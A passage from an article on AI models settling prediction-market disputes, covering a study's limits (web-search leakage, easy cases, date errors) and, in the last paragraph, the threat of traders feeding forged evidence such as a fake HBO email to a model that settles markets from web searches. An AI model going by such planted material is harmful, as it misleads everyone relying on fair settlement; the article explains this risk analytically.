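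Those results may overstate how well the models perform. Wen and colleagues instructed them to use only information from before the ruling, but a model that searched the web could still have come across a later article that reported it. The sample also seems to include easy cases. In the typical history Wen and colleagues give, somebody disputes a proposal and the next proposal stands without a vote.

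All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Many of their errors involved dates, which matters because more than half of UMA's votes end in a ruling of "too early". A better model could fix the date errors, but it couldn't determine what "suit" meant to people who had never agreed on a definition.

People with money at stake would also try to mislead a model that settled markets from web searches. In a $44 million Polymarket market in 2024, traders bet on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto. Rahman and colleagues describe fake evidence that circulated before the broadcast, including a forged email from an HBO executive and invented end credits. Traders largely ignored the forgeries, but if a model settled the market, it would become the main target for such material.
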